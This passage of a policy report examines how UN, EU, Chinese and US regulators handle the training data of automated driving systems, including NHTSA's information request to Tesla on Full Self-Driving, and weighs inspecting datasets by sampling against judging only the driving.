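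WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, had made a more specific proposal, dated 22 September 2025 and recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Guidance proposal for AI Dataset Assessment for Automated Driving Systems* (2025). Neither the subjects listed for the September 2026 version of the guidance nor the work items for the next phase include dataset assessment, so the UN groups don't seem to have taken it up as a separate topic. Parts of the proposal could still appear under safety management or the safety case.

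A separate UN working group deals with AI in vehicles. The forum adopted the group's terms of reference in June 2025 (GlobalAutoRegs, *AI informal group status report to WP.29*, 2025). The group's draft reference document identifies risks at five stages in the life of an AI system, including data management. An April 2026 version, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, said that current regulations may need evaluation to see whether they cover AI-specific testing and updating. In 2023, carmakers and suppliers said existing UN rules were still effective for machine learning as vehicles then used it (GlobalAutoRegs, *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning*, 2023).

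The AI informal group heard a presentation on ISO/PAS 8800 in June 2026 and limited its use cases to driving functions. The group had not finished its own document that month and asked for another year (GlobalAutoRegs, *AI informal group status report to WP.29*, 2026). WP.29 agreed, so a formal version is due in June 2027. It will be a reference document, which manufacturers will not have to follow unless a regulation requires it.

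Binding requirements are more likely to come from amendments to R185 and GTR 26. In October 2026 Japan asked the experts to consider end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan is concerned that these systems' decisions are hard to inspect and reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. Japan proposed identifying the issues first, then discussing possible requirements before drafting amendments.

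Under the timetable in GlobalAutoRegs, intermediate draft amendments are due by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029. R185 is expected to enter into force about a year after the working party approved it in January 2026. At the same pace, a data requirement in the first set of amendments would apply from early 2029, and one in the last set from early 2030.

### The EU's indirect rule on data

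Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage how they collect, label and clean their training data. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their intended purpose.

As adopted in 2024, however, the Act does not apply Article 10 directly to vehicles under EU type-approval law, because Article 2(2) exempts them from most of the Act's provisions. Article 109, which does apply, amends the EU's vehicle safety law, Regulation 2019/2144, to require the Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 10, into account when it writes detailed vehicle rules about AI safety components. A carmaker would therefore have a duty about training data only if the Commission put one into those rules.

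Regulation 2022/1426 is a set of such rules, but the Commission adopted it two years before the AI Act. It covers automated valet parking and fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area or on a fixed route. A manufacturer has to describe, among other things, the ODD, sensors, maps, software architecture, acceptance criteria and choice of test scenarios. In the 2022 version, the entries on the system's design and safety concept don't mention training data. The closest entry is "Means by which the realization of ADS logic is determined". A manufacturer could use it to explain how it selected and filtered its clips, or could write only that the logic is a neural network.

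Applying Article 10 to driving data might not exclude risky manoeuvres either, because a correctly labelled clip of a dangerous cut-in is free of errors. An authority could argue that such a clip isn't relevant to teaching a car to drive safely, but a manufacturer could object that the clip represents real traffic.

### China and the United States

China helped write GTR 26 and plans stricter rules of its own. In June 2026 its industry ministry said it was speeding up work on mandatory national standards for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, with more detailed technical requirements than the global regulation. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) also mentions stronger requirements for training, but this means teaching people to use the systems properly. The announcement, as Xinhua reports it, doesn't mention the data that the systems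 learn from.

In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. It opened a docket on 31 July 2026 and will take comments for a year. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible chapters, including safety cases, safety management, and "Data Monitoring Capture Reporting and Governance". Data governance could include training data, but the rest of that title suggests NHTSA mainly means data from cars in use.

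NHTSA can also demand information when it suspects a defect. On 3 December 2025 it wrote to Tesla about Full Self-Driving (FSD), a learned driving system, in investigation PE25012. The letter, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), cites 62 complaints, 14 incident reports filed under a standing order and four media reports. They allege that cars drove through red lights, entered lanes meant for oncoming traffic, or went straight on from lanes marked for turning.

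The letter contains 11 numbered requests, one of them with 33 parts. NHTSA asked for the number of miles driven with FSD switched on, and for the software version in use at each incident. It made no separate request for training data. But it defined the system under investigation as including the "hardware, software, data, and systems" that contribute to its operation, so several requests could reach the data indirectly:

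| Request | What NHTSA asked for | When training data could come up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation | If the car recognised a red light and still planned to go |
| 8 | Every test, study or analysis related to the violations | If Tesla had searched its clips for similar violations |
| 9 | Every related change to the design or software, with reasons | If Tesla had added or removed clips to correct the behaviour |
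| 10 | How the system works and what its limits are | If the explanation covers how the network learned to respond to signals |
| 11 | Tesla's own view of the cause | If Tesla believed that the data was responsible |

In each case, Tesla would mention the training data only if it had already investigated the data or considered it relevant. NHTSA did not ask how many training clips show a driver running a red light or whether Tesla removes them.

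The letter does not show that the training data caused the violations. The camera system may have misidentified a signal, or the map may have conflicted with the camera images, a possibility NHTSA specifically asked about. The network might also have learned the wrong cue from clips that showed only lawful driving. Tesla's claim that almost nobody stops fully at stop signs is not evidence about this case, because rolling stops aren't among the violations NHTSA listed.

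The timelines in request 5 could narrow down the cause. If a car classified a red light as green, investigators should look first at perception and its labels. If it recognised the red light and went anyway, the learned behaviour is a more likely cause, and the clips are worth examining. But an end-to-end network may not classify the light in a separate step, in which case the recording might not distinguish the two explanations.

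### Should authorities inspect the data or judge only the driving?

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the terms of reference for amending R185 and GTR 26 require proposals to be performance-based and technology-neutral. A rule about behaviour applies equally to a network trained on clips, a network trained by self-play and a program with no network. A general requirement to check recorded driving would fit badly with the principle of neutrality, because some systems don't use any.

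An authority would also have trouble setting a limit, because nobody has shown what residual rate of risky clips is acceptable. An official pass might also give buyers more confidence than the evidence justifies. Judging behaviour avoids this problem, and authorities can use some of the same measures after a car is on sale. The European Commission has proposed monitoring near misses and risky behaviour as well as crashes. In tests on recordings from the American SHRP 2 study, distance headway scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832 at separating crashes from normal driving, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance.

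Examining a car's behaviour alone is less useful when a failure is rare or nobody can explain it. Suppose a car turns into an oncoming lane once in two million kilometres. Repeating the drive may not reproduce the failure, and a retrained network that passes a few thousand tests may still have it. Access to the training data would let investigators search for clips with the same road layout, see what the drivers did and check the labels. They might find nothing, but without access they would depend on the manufacturer's explanation.

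Carmakers have commercial reasons to resist such access. Driving data is expensive to collect, and the choice of clips may reveal how a company trains its models. These are good reasons not to publish a dataset, but weaker reasons to withhold it from an authority. NHTSA already has a procedure for confidential business information, under which a company submits a complete version for the agency and a redacted one for the public. The problem is harder when the driving system comes from a supplier, because the carmaker can't show an assessor data that the supplier won't share. In a paper on approving such systems separately from the vehicle, the United Kingdom and its approval authority list possible withholding of information as one of the difficulties.

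Privacy also limits inspection, because clips can show faces, number plates and homes, and most of the people affected never agreed to the recording. An authority could avoid viewing the clips by asking the manufacturer to run a data predicate on object positions and report only the counts. But this would miss the risky clips that matter most to an outside auditor, those whose labels omit a car or a cyclist. To find them, inspectors could watch a random sample of video at the manufacturer's premises and take away only their findings. Faces and plates could be blurred, since this would rarely hide whether a driver left enough room.

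Inspectors can't review a whole driving dataset, but they can review a sample. One person would need about 40 years to watch the 80,000 hours of driving behind Alpamayo-R1. At the same pace, one person could watch 30,000 clips in a month, which would cost little compared with developing a driving system. The authority would have to choose the clips itself. The manufacturer could first hand over a list of all its clips with a fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors would then pick clips at random from the list, and the fingerprints would prevent the manufacturer from swapping a reckless clip for a harmless one.

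Inspecting every dataset before approval seems hard to justify while no one knows how the risky clips left after filtering affect driving. Authorities could begin by asking each manufacturer which rules it used to filter its data and how it checked the result. They could reserve sampling for safety cases that rely on the data and for failures they can't explain through testing. Sampling would work only if the manufacturer kept the clips. The recording device that the UN rules require stores what happens while the car is driving, but not the training data. Authorities would need a separate rule requiring manufacturers to keep the training list, labels and clips for each software version still in use, because a manufacturer might otherwise delete or relabel them years before an investigation.
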